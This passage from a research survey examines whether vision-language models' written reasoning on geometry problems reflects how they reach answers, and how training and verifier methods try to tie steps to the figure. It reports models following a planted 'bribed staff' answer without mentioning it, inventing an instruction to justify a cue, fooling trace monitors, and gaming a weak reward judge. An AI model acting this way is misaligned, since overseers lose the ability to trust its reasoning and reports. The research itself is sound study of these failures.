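A more direct measure is the first step after which the model's preferred answer never changes, counting the point before any reasoning as step 0. With no limit on the length of the trace, when Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct answered correctly, its preferred answer stopped changing after 1.30 steps on average, and in at least half of those cases it was already fixed at step 0. The average was 4.78 steps for the reasoning version, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. For InternVL3.5-8B, it was 0.94 steps in ordinary mode and 2.00 in thinking mode.

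Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking also settled on its right answers later than on its wrong ones, with a median of 6 steps for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. That fits the idea that many of its errors are early guesses that it never revises. But the steps after an early answer can still be useful. A model can start with 70° as its answer and use the trace to check it, and it might have changed the answer if the check had failed.

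#### Cutting the trace short

The researchers also measured accuracy after cutting each trace at different points. The Qwen3-VL reasoning models became steadily more accurate on MathVerse as they received more of their trace, while the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions changed little. On ScienceQA, a set of illustrated school science questions, accuracy was high from the start and stayed roughly flat for most models. As in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, the trace mattered less when the model could already answer the question.

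Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested whether reasoning traces correct mistakes by comparing each answer given before any reasoning with the final answer. They define net gain as the share of initially wrong answers that become right, minus the share of initially right answers that become wrong. The figures below come from their published counts for the two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models.

| Model and MathVerse version | Right before the trace | Right after it | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
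|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, text dominant | 62.4% | 77.5% | 58.5% | 11.0% | 0.48 |
| Thinking, text dominant | 29.1% | 70.4% | 59.9% | 3.9% | 0.56 |
| Instruct, vision only | 35.1% | 57.8% | 51.6% | 30.7% | 0.21 |
| Thinking, vision only | 24.8% | 58.3% | 49.4% | 14.8% | 0.35 |

The reasoning model has the higher net gain mainly because it changes fewer right answers to wrong ones. It does not correct a much larger share of its wrong answers. It also starts from a much lower base. Before it writes anything, it scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

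The model therefore couldn't give most of its right answers immediately, which is good evidence that the trace helped produce them. One could object that this model always reasons before it answers in normal use, so demanding an instant answer is unfamiliar and may underestimate what it can solve without a trace. The instruction-tuned version of the same model gets 62% right immediately, which suggests that the objection is at least partly right.

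The instruction-tuned model also uses its trace more than the description "settles early" implies. The trace corrected 96 answers and made 30 correct ones wrong on the text-dominant version, and on the vision-only version it corrected 146 and made 47 wrong. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues write that instruction-tuned models have their largest net gains on vision-only problems, but by these counts this model's net gain is lowest there, because it loses nearly a third of the answers that were right at first. Its accuracy still rises most on those problems, by 23 points.

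#### Three traces

In one text-dominant problem, two straight lines cross at O and angle 1 is 50°. The figure shows angle 2 opposite angle 1, so the two angles are equal. Before Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking wrote a trace, its leading answer was 50°, which is correct. After a first step that only restated the problem, its leading answer was 130°. In later steps, the model wrote that the two angles were adjacent and added up to 180°, and it kept 130° as its answer.

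The model therefore had the wrong answer before it wrote down the misread relation. This looks like a justification after the fact, but the model may have misread the figure internally before answering. In that case, the trace shows the real error, though only after the answer.

The second problem asks for an angle of a pentagon inscribed in a circle. InternVL3-38B calculated 130°, which wasn't one of the options (50°, 75°, 80° and 100°), and then chose 100°, the correct answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues present this as a case where the explanation may not reflect how the model really chose its answer. But the written reasoning could still have led to the answer, since 100° is the closest option to 130°. Lanham and colleagues found that their model often picked the closest option when its reasoning led to a result that wasn't listed.

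That explanation doesn't work for the third trace, for which the researchers planted a claim in the prompt that a bribed staff member had revealed the answer, 90°. Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated 55°, noted that this wasn't an option, and answered 90°, although 50° and 60° were much closer options. The planted answer is by far the most likely reason for the choice, but the bribe never appears in the trace.

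#### Can a reader tell what the model relied on?

This last trace comes from a larger experiment on misleading text. The researchers used MathVerse's vision-only version, where the image contains the whole problem, and planted a wrong answer in the prompt. The answer came from a professor, the user, a bribed staff member or a line of debugging code. They tested two instruction-tuned Qwen models and two reasoning ones, and kept the problems that each model normally solved in more than half of ten attempts. They measured the effect of the cue as

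Pr(planted answer | cue) − Pr(planted answer | no cue).

Every type of cue except the debugging code consistently pulled the models towards the wrong answer, and the professor cue had more influence than the user cue. Since the models could normally solve these problems from the image, the text overrode evidence they could use.

Another model then monitored the traces in two versions of the task. In the first, the monitor was told that there might be a hint and had to decide whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the second, it was not told about hints and had to decide whether the monitored model had relied mainly on the image or the text.

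The first task was easier with reasoning models because they often mentioned the cue. In one trace, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly derived a length of 2√3, noticed that the professor's answer was 6, and answered 6, claiming that the user had told it to follow the professor. The trace shows that the cue influenced the answer, but the model invented the instruction, which does not appear in the prompt.

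The second task was harder with reasoning models because the monitor often mistook their long, coherent traces for genuine readings of the image. Contradictions like the jump from 55° to 90° were easier to see in the instruction-tuned models' shorter traces. In a limited check, GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, did about as well on this task as the original monitor. Like the monitor in this task, anyone who grades ordinary diagram solutions doesn't know which cue to look for.

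### The case that traces are mostly justification

If a model already prefers its final answer before it writes its reasoning trace, the simplest explanation is that the trace justifies that answer after the fact. On the text-dominant version, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct gave 338 right answers after its trace, and it already had the right answer before the trace in 242 of those cases (72%). Tests with planted cues show that a trace can leave out what changed the answer, and the MIRAGE experiments show that models can write convincing perception steps about images they never received.

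Models also break rules they have just stated. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of outline drawings of familiar objects, with between 0% and 100% of the object's area coloured in. They asked how much of an object must be red for it to count as red, and then what colour the object was. For objects in their usual colours, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one trace, it set the threshold at 50% and wrote that an apple was "predominantly white", but still called it red.

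The models could estimate the coloured area accurately, so poor perception doesn't explain why their answers conflicted with their stated reasoning. For plain shapes with no usual colour, their judgements resembled people's. The models seem to have relied on prior knowledge that apples are red, despite the reasoning they gave. The geometric equivalent would be a trace that correctly reports an angle of 85° and then treats it as a right angle because such problems usually have one.

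This evidence is strong against the claim that the written steps always determine the answer, but weaker against the claim that they usually do in mathematics. What colour to call a half-coloured apple is a matter of judgement, and a model can answer without calculating anything. In many geometry problems, the model must work out several results that depend on earlier ones, and it may have no answer to justify until it has done so.

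### The case that traces help produce the answer

Editing a model's written reasoning often changes its answer. Lanham and colleagues found this on algebra problems, and the same happened with images in the planted-sentence experiments. These results are hard to explain if the written reasoning has no influence on the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava went further and estimated how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. Let x be the question, xₕ the same question with a hint, and c and cₕ the traces that the model writes for each. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it receives question x and trace c. The direct and indirect effects of the hint are averages over all questions of

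direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the original trace. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but supply the trace that the model wrote with the hint present. If the trace only justified an answer the model had already reached, the indirect effect would be zero.

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces never mentioned the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata gave the answer outright, and smaller when black squares marked it more subtly. For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning the trace it wrote under the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

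These results establish that a trace can carry the influence of a hint it doesn't mention, but not that the reasoning in the trace carried it. Some of the traces state an answer, and the experiment with recoloured photographs showed that a stated answer alone can account for the whole effect. The questions also had no images and were about science and common knowledge.

For diagram problems, the best evidence that the written reasoning contributes to the answer is Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's low accuracy before it reasons. On the text-dominant version, it answered 307 problems correctly after reasoning, 185 of which it had gotten wrong beforehand. Only 5 answers went from right to wrong. Some of these changes may be luck, but chance can't explain such a large imbalance.

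Both positions fit the data if the role of the trace depends on how hard the problem is for the model. A model that can immediately identify ∠ACB as 70° doesn't need its proof, so the proof is more likely to be a justification. On a problem with ten dependent steps, the model probably needs to write down intermediate results and use them. This would also explain why larger models depended less on their traces in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues. If so, traces on routine school geometry will become less informative about how the answer was reached as models improve, even if every step is correct.

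The pattern isn't exact, though. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, traces often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

### What users of commercial models see

Tests that cut or edit a reasoning trace require access to it. Researchers have that access with open-weight models such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL, but the main commercial services restrict it.

According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation that covers Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning trace of its current Claude models. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning text by default, and some of them may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer when asked.

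OpenAI provides the raw reasoning trace for its open-weight gpt-oss models but not for its hosted ones, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. When Balasubramanian and colleagues tested o4-mini in 2025, they received a detailed summary of its reasoning. Google's Gemini models didn't return their traces then either, so the researchers prompted those models to write out their reasoning in the final answer. The researchers suspect they missed some mentions of cues because of this indirect access.

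A summary of the reasoning may not match the full trace, which adds a second question of faithfulness. If a summary wrongly gives ∠AOB as 110°, the original model may have misread the figure, or the summarising model may have introduced the error. A cue missing from the summary may still appear in the full trace. Anthropic's thinking model never receives the summary, so the summary can't have helped produce the answer.

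The model normally writes the worked solution in its final response after the hidden reasoning, when it has probably settled on an answer. The solution may be correct and may closely follow the hidden reasoning, but a reader can't compare the two. Outsiders can still test what the answer depends on, for example by planting a hint or changing a 140° label in the diagram to 100°, but they can't cut short or edit the hidden reasoning because they never receive it.

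## Training methods and tools meant to keep steps tied to the figure

Most reasoning models learn from an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. The isosceles trace and the correct proof of the circle problem both end in 70°, so they get the same reward.

The usual training algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes several traces for one problem, a program gives each trace i a reward rᵢ, and the trace's advantage is

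Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes every token of a trace more likely if the trace's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the group contains the correct proof and the three faulty traces. The misread trace gets a reward of 0 and the others get 1, so the advantages are −1.73 for the misread trace and +0.58 for each of the others. Training reinforces "CA = CB" as strongly as the inscribed angle theorem. It also discourages the valid halving step in the misread trace as much as the misreading.

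Over many problems, an outcome reward somewhat discourages bad habits, because a model that assumes equal sides will often get wrong answers on other problems. But it discourages a habit only to the extent that the habit leads to wrong answers.

### More right answers, much the same perception

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (*Perception-R1*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the geometry problems in Geometry3K to see what outcome training changes. Annotators then read the trained model's reasoning traces on 50 geometry problems from MathVista and looked for mistakes in describing the figure that mattered to the solution.

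| Out of 50 problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30 | 38 |
| Traces with no such misdescription | 22 | 24 |
| Right answers despite a misdescription | 11 | 15 |

After outcome training, the share of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers that came with a misdescribed figure barely changed, going from 37% to 39%. For an older model, Qwen2-VL-7B, the share fell slightly, from 4 of 19 (21%) to 5 of 28 (18%). Outcome training therefore didn't clearly make the problem worse, but it raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy much more than its perception. Xiao and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in perception for either model, though 50 problems are too few to rule out a moderate one.

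In one printed trace, the model has to find half the length of a chord in a circle with centre G and radius 26. It computes √(RG² − GE²) = √(26² − 10²) = 24, but the figure contains no segment RG. An outcome reward still gives the trace full marks because the final answer is correct.

### Paying for correct readings

Xiao and colleagues added a second reward for reading the figure correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro first solved the training problems, and the researchers kept the solutions with right answers. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B, then extracted the facts that each solution had taken from the figure, such as GE = 10. This produced fact lists for 1,442 problems. During training, the same text-only model compares each new trace with the list and computes

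visual reward = facts the trace states correctly / facts on the list.

For the circle problem, the list would include ∠AOB = 140°. The misread trace gets no credit for that fact, and neither does the isosceles trace, which never mentions the label. This improves on the outcome reward. But the 210 trace already gets the credit, and the isosceles trace could get it by opening with "The figure shows ∠AOB = 140°" and then ignoring the label, because this reward has no penalty for additional false statements.

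The average score over eight benchmarks was 50.6 with plain outcome training and 53.0 with the full method. The visual reward had made traces repetitive, so Xiao and colleagues also added a penalty for repetition. The penalty without the visual reward brought the average to 51.7, so not all of the gain came from the visual reward.

There is also direct evidence of better grounding. Compared with the untrained model, perception changed from wrong to right on ten of the same 50 MathVista problems and from right to wrong on two, which implies that 30 traces had sound perception, up from 22. Plain outcome training is a fairer baseline, and it produced 24 such traces. A gap of six in 50 is much weaker evidence. These counts don't measure faithfulness, since a model can state a fact correctly without using it.

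The method depends heavily on the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the visual reward rose quickly and levelled off early, while accuracy on MathVerse ended at 46.1%, below the untrained model's 47.4%. The model had apparently learned to earn the judge's reward instead of reading the figure. When the researchers kept the stronger judge but randomly reversed 20% of its decisions, the average was 51.5, about the same as with the repetition penalty and no visual reward.

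The choice of problems matters too. In a sample from Geometry3K, 82% of the extracted facts could be read only from the figure. In a sample from another collection, GeoQA+, only 25% could, while 39% restated the problem text and 36% required some reasoning. A visual reward on GeoQA+ problems would mostly reinforce something other than reading the figure.

### Finding the words that depend on the figure

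*Faithful-MR1* describes a two-stage method for training attention directly. Given each training image with its question and correct answer, Gemini 3 Flash first draws boxes around the relevant parts of the image.

In the first stage, called anchoring, the model learns to produce a special focus token before it starts reasoning. Let s be the share of that token's attention that falls inside the boxes. Fine-tuning adds the loss

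−0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s),

which is lowest at s = 0.8. The token therefore learns to put about 80% of its attention on the boxed regions.

The second stage, called reinforcing, uses a masked copy of the image with the boxed regions hidden. The model writes a trace from the original image. The system then runs the same words through the model twice, once with each image, and compares the predictions at every position t:

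Dₜ = KL(pₜ ‖ p̃ₜ).

Here pₜ and p̃ₜ are the probabilities for the next token with the original and the masked image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In "The figure shows ∠AOB = 140°", hiding the label should greatly change the prediction at "140" but barely change the one at "figure". Tokens with a high Dₜ count as dependent on the figure. A trace gets an extra reward if its final answer is right and those tokens attend to the image more than twice as strongly as the other tokens do.

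The masked-image comparison is a causal test because only the image changes, but it is better at finding where a model reads the figure than where it uses the reading. Once "140°" is in the trace, the model can copy it from there, so a later step that halves it may not change when the label is masked. A false statement can also depend on the figure. If C appears to be in the middle of the arc, the drawing may lead the model to write "CA = CB", and the trace can still receive the extra reward because it ends in 70°.

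The ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B separates the contributions:

| Training | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Outcome reward | 47.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then outcome reward | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuning with the focus token, then outcome reward | 49.2 |
| Full method | 51.3 |

The attention reward accounts for 2.1 of the 3.4 points gained over plain outcome training. When Tian and colleagues rewarded attention to the image, accuracy barely changed. Restricting the reward to tokens that depend on the figure may explain the difference, but the benchmarks also differ, and the ablation doesn't include a version that rewards attention at every token.

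The method improves answers but hasn't been shown to improve grounding, because the trained model states fewer of the critical facts correctly than the base model does and uses about the same share overall. The most encouraging result is on DynaMath, which gives credit only if a model solves all ten variants of a question. The method scored 26.8% there, compared with 22.2% for outcome training, which suggests somewhat less reliance on shortcuts that work for only some variants.

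Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. The Perception-R1 model gets 54.3% on MathVerse in its own paper and 48.7% in *Faithful-MR1*, a bigger difference than most of the gains described here.

### Writing the figure as code

Both of these methods still apply an advantage to a whole trace. *Learning Where Outcomes Change* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to give credit to individual decisions with a training method called CE-GRPO. This requires a trace with clearly marked steps, and the researchers call their trace format Code-CoT.

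In a first test of whether code helps at all, Gemini 3.1 Pro translated MathVerse figures into drawing code, and other models received the code along with the figure. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 60.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 87.9% to 91.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. With the figure withheld, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51.2% using Gemini's code but only 34.6% using its own, so the small model's weak point was translating the figure.

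A Code-CoT response therefore starts with a line-numbered program that redraws the figure, followed by a one-line plan. The model then alternates ordinary reasoning with actions that quote lines of the program, add an auxiliary construction or set up coordinates. In the circle problem, one line might record that ∠AOB is 140°, and the model would quote that line before halving the angle.

A checker confirms that the code runs and that each quotation matches the line it cites. A response with a broken format gets a reward of −1. Any other response gets 1 for a right answer and up to 0.3 for valid actions, minus penalties for faults such as repetition.

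The quotation check compares the trace with the model's own code, not with the figure. If the code records a misread label of 110°, the model can quote it and pass. A well-formatted version of the misread trace could still earn 0.3, and a version of the isosceles trace that writes CA = CB into the code could earn the full 1.3.

#### Branching from a chosen step

Half of the training uses ordinary GRPO on whole traces. The other half works as follows.

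1. The system splits an existing trace at its step markers and picks one step. This is usually the first reasoning step after the code, unless the model was clearly less certain at a later one.
2. It keeps everything before that step and has the model write four new continuations, each ending in an answer.
3. It compares the rewards of those four continuations and updates the model only on the newly written text.

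Suppose the shared beginning correctly records the 140° angle and C's position on the major arc. Two continuations use the inscribed angle theorem to halve the angle and get 70°. A third also gets 70°, but by assuming CA = CB, which the problem doesn't give. The fourth puts C on the minor arc and answers 110°. Training now discourages the fourth continuation without penalising the correct code that came before it. But the third gets as much credit as the two that use the theorem, because the reward for each continuation still depends mainly on its answer.

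Branching always starts after the drawing code, so the code is part of the shared beginning, which receives no update. Only the ordinary half of the training can therefore correct a misread label.

Guo and colleagues report these averages over nine geometry benchmarks, all for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 67.95% |
| Asked to use Code-CoT, with no training | 49.26% |
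| Fine-tuned on 18,302 Code-CoT traces | 69.55% |
| Then ordinary GRPO | 72.61% |
| Or CE-GRPO, branching at random steps | 72.48% |
| Or CE-GRPO, branching at chosen steps | 76.04% |

Branching at random steps did no better than ordinary GRPO, so the choice of step seems to matter. The largest gains over ordinary GRPO came on problems with many dependent steps. On GeoLaux-mini, where solutions need auxiliary lines, accuracy rose from 75.45% to 90.61%. On Geometry3K it fell from 70.29% to 67.40%. On two tests of direct figure reading, it fell by 0.7 points on one and rose by 2.4 on the other. These results are consistent with local credit improving deduction more than perception.

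Guo and colleagues also measured what share of the visible facts the drawing code captured in 100 MathVerse problems. It was 55% for the original model when prompted to use the format, 70% after fine-tuning and 80% after CE-GRPO. These were text-dominant problems, so the model could have copied many of the facts from the text. The measure also doesn't count invented facts. There is no score for ordinary GRPO, so the gain from 70% to 80% may not come from branching.

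Results on MathVerse's vision-only version are better evidence that the model got more from the figure. Accuracy on that version rose from 39.85% for the original model to 54.95%, but stayed at about 69% on the text-dominant version.

The model still has access to the image, so its answers may not depend on the code. One could test this by changing 140 to 120 in the finished code and checking whether the answer changes from 70° to 60°.

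### Measuring an exact drawing

An outside program can check a model's steps without any extra training. *Draw2Think* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2026) connects Gemini 3 Flash to GeoGebra, a program for exact geometric constructions. The model proposes an action, such as drawing a perpendicular. GeoGebra carries it out or rejects it and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The model can also use GeoGebra to measure a length or an angle.

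For the circle problem, the model could use GeoGebra to draw the circle, place A and B so that angle AOB is 140°, put C anywhere on the major arc, and measure angle ACB, which would come out as 70°. This is a measurement, not a proof, but it is exact for the figure the model built.

GeoGebra helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others. In this table, "fixed" is the number of problems that only the version with GeoGebra solved, and "broken" is the number that only the version without it solved.

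| Benchmark | Without GeoGebra | With GeoGebra | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolidGeo, hardest level | 59.9% | 76.3% | 36 | 7 |
| GeoSketch | 81.8% | 85.9% | 26 | 10 |
| MathVerse, plane geometry | 87.5% | 91.0% | 29 | 11 |
| OlympiadBench | 89.3% | 89.3% | 4 | 4 |
| Geometry3K | 98.2% | 95.3% | 6 | 23 |
| PGPS9K | 94.5% | 90.5% | 13 | 53 |

The losses came on textbook problems that the model already solved nearly every time. Hu and colleagues suggest that building a figure for these problems adds chances for error without giving the model anything it lacks.

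The main risk is that the model constructs the wrong drawing. GeoGebra measures its drawing correctly, but it can't check whether the drawing matches the problem. If the model misreads angle AOB as 110° instead of 140°, GeoGebra will measure angle ACB as exactly 55°. If the problem gives no value for angle AOB, the model has to choose one to draw the figure, and GeoGebra will return a precise measurement based on that invented value.

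Hu and colleagues checked the drawings for 256 problems against formal descriptions. The drawings satisfied 95.9% of the 13,254 conditions tested, but only 84.0% of the drawings satisfied every condition, so the model was working with a drawing that had at least one error in about one problem in six.

Between 74% and 91% of the right answers used at least one value returned by GeoGebra. Removing the measuring tools lowered accuracy on a set of 379 problems from 96.3% to 92.1%. Some answers therefore depended on the measurements, but the model could reach most of the right answers without them.

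### Checking every premise of a proof

A symbolic verifier checks the argument as well as the result. In *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification*, a model receives a geometry problem as formal statements and must write a proof in which every step names a theorem from a fixed list. The verifier reports the first error it finds, and the model can try again.

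The verifier checks for three kinds of error: a badly written step, a theorem whose premises the proof hasn't established, and a proof that doesn't determine the answer. The second kind covers invented givens. The verifier would reject the isosceles trace because CA = CB appears neither in the problem nor in an earlier step, and it would reject the 210 trace because no theorem on the list yields the subtraction. If someone deleted the 140° from the problem, the verifier would detect that several answers were possible, whereas GeoGebra would measure whichever angle the model had drawn.

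The table shows the share of 50 problems for which each model produced a valid proof. For the results in the last column, the prompt also included worked proofs of similar problems and a shorter list of relevant theorems.

| Model | One attempt | Up to five attempts with feedback | The same, with similar proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 10% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 58% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 58% | 78% |
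| GPT-5 | 44% | 80% | 96% |

The gain in the third column probably comes partly from having five attempts instead of one, so it doesn't measure the value of the feedback alone. The verifier makes the extra attempts useful because it can identify a valid proof without knowing the answer.

Without the similar proofs, o1 found the right numerical answer to 45 of the 50 problems within 15 attempts but produced a valid proof for only 26. That gap overstates how often its reasoning was unsound, because the most common errors were in the notation. Models usually corrected those after feedback. Unestablished premises were the rarest kind of error but often remained after repeated attempts.

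The models in this experiment were not given a figure. A real diagram first has to be translated into formal statements, which the verifier accepts as true. A translation that recorded 110° would lead to a formally valid proof that angle ACB is 55°. In tests by Kang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash got every statement right for only about two thirds of the PGPS9K figures. Their attention steering is meant to improve this translation.

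In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid the translation problem in training data by starting from a formal construction rather than a diagram. Their program generates the construction, then uses it both to derive a proof by symbolic deduction and to draw the diagram, so the figure and the premises agree. They produced a million such problems and used them to train a 2-billion-parameter model that suggests auxiliary constructions, while a symbolic engine checks the deductions. The system solved 29 of 30 problems in a standard set from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

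This shows how much checked deduction can prove once the premises are settled. But a textbook figure doesn't come with its formal construction, so using a verifier still requires reading the figure accurately.

### Rewriting the steps that don't match

Uppaal and colleagues use a second model, the detector, to check perception steps against the image itself as the original model writes its reasoning. When the detector flags the first perception step that doesn't match, the original model rewrites that step, with up to three attempts, and continues from the new version. This method needs no training, whereas Lyu and colleagues trained models on recovery examples to teach them to correct a false opening sentence.

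Asking the model to rewrite flagged steps often fails. Of 5,532 flagged steps, the model fixed 2,096 on the first attempt, 794 on the second and 425 on the third. The other 2,217 (40%) still didn't pass. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model probably can't see the relevant detail in those cases, so asking again doesn't help.

The most useful comparison uses the same reasoning model, ThinkLite-VL, and changes only the detector. The 300 questions come from MMVP and don't focus on geometry.

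| Detector | Ungrounded perception steps | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

Using Claude or Qwen as the detector reduced ungrounded steps by almost the same amount, but one led to 14 more right answers and the other to 9 fewer. Chance could account for much of either change. Still, a large improvement in measured grounding didn't reliably improve accuracy. With Claude as the detector, another reasoning model, OpenVLThinker, went from 11.8% ungrounded steps to 2.3%, while its accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.7%.

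A trace can become better grounded without becoming more useful. A model that wrongly reads a label as 110° can pass the detector by writing "The figure shows an angle at O", which is true but doesn't help find angle ACB. A detector can also reject a correct reading and push the model towards a different one. If the model reaches its answer directly from the image and the question, correcting the written steps may not change the answer.

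On a question with two options, telling a model that its reading is wrong comes close to telling it the answer. Some of the accuracy gain with Claude may therefore come from what Claude could see rather than from better reasoning by ThinkLite-VL.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged the final traces, and its agreement with a related model may also account for part of the Claude detector's lower rate of ungrounded steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen detector did nearly as well with the same judge.
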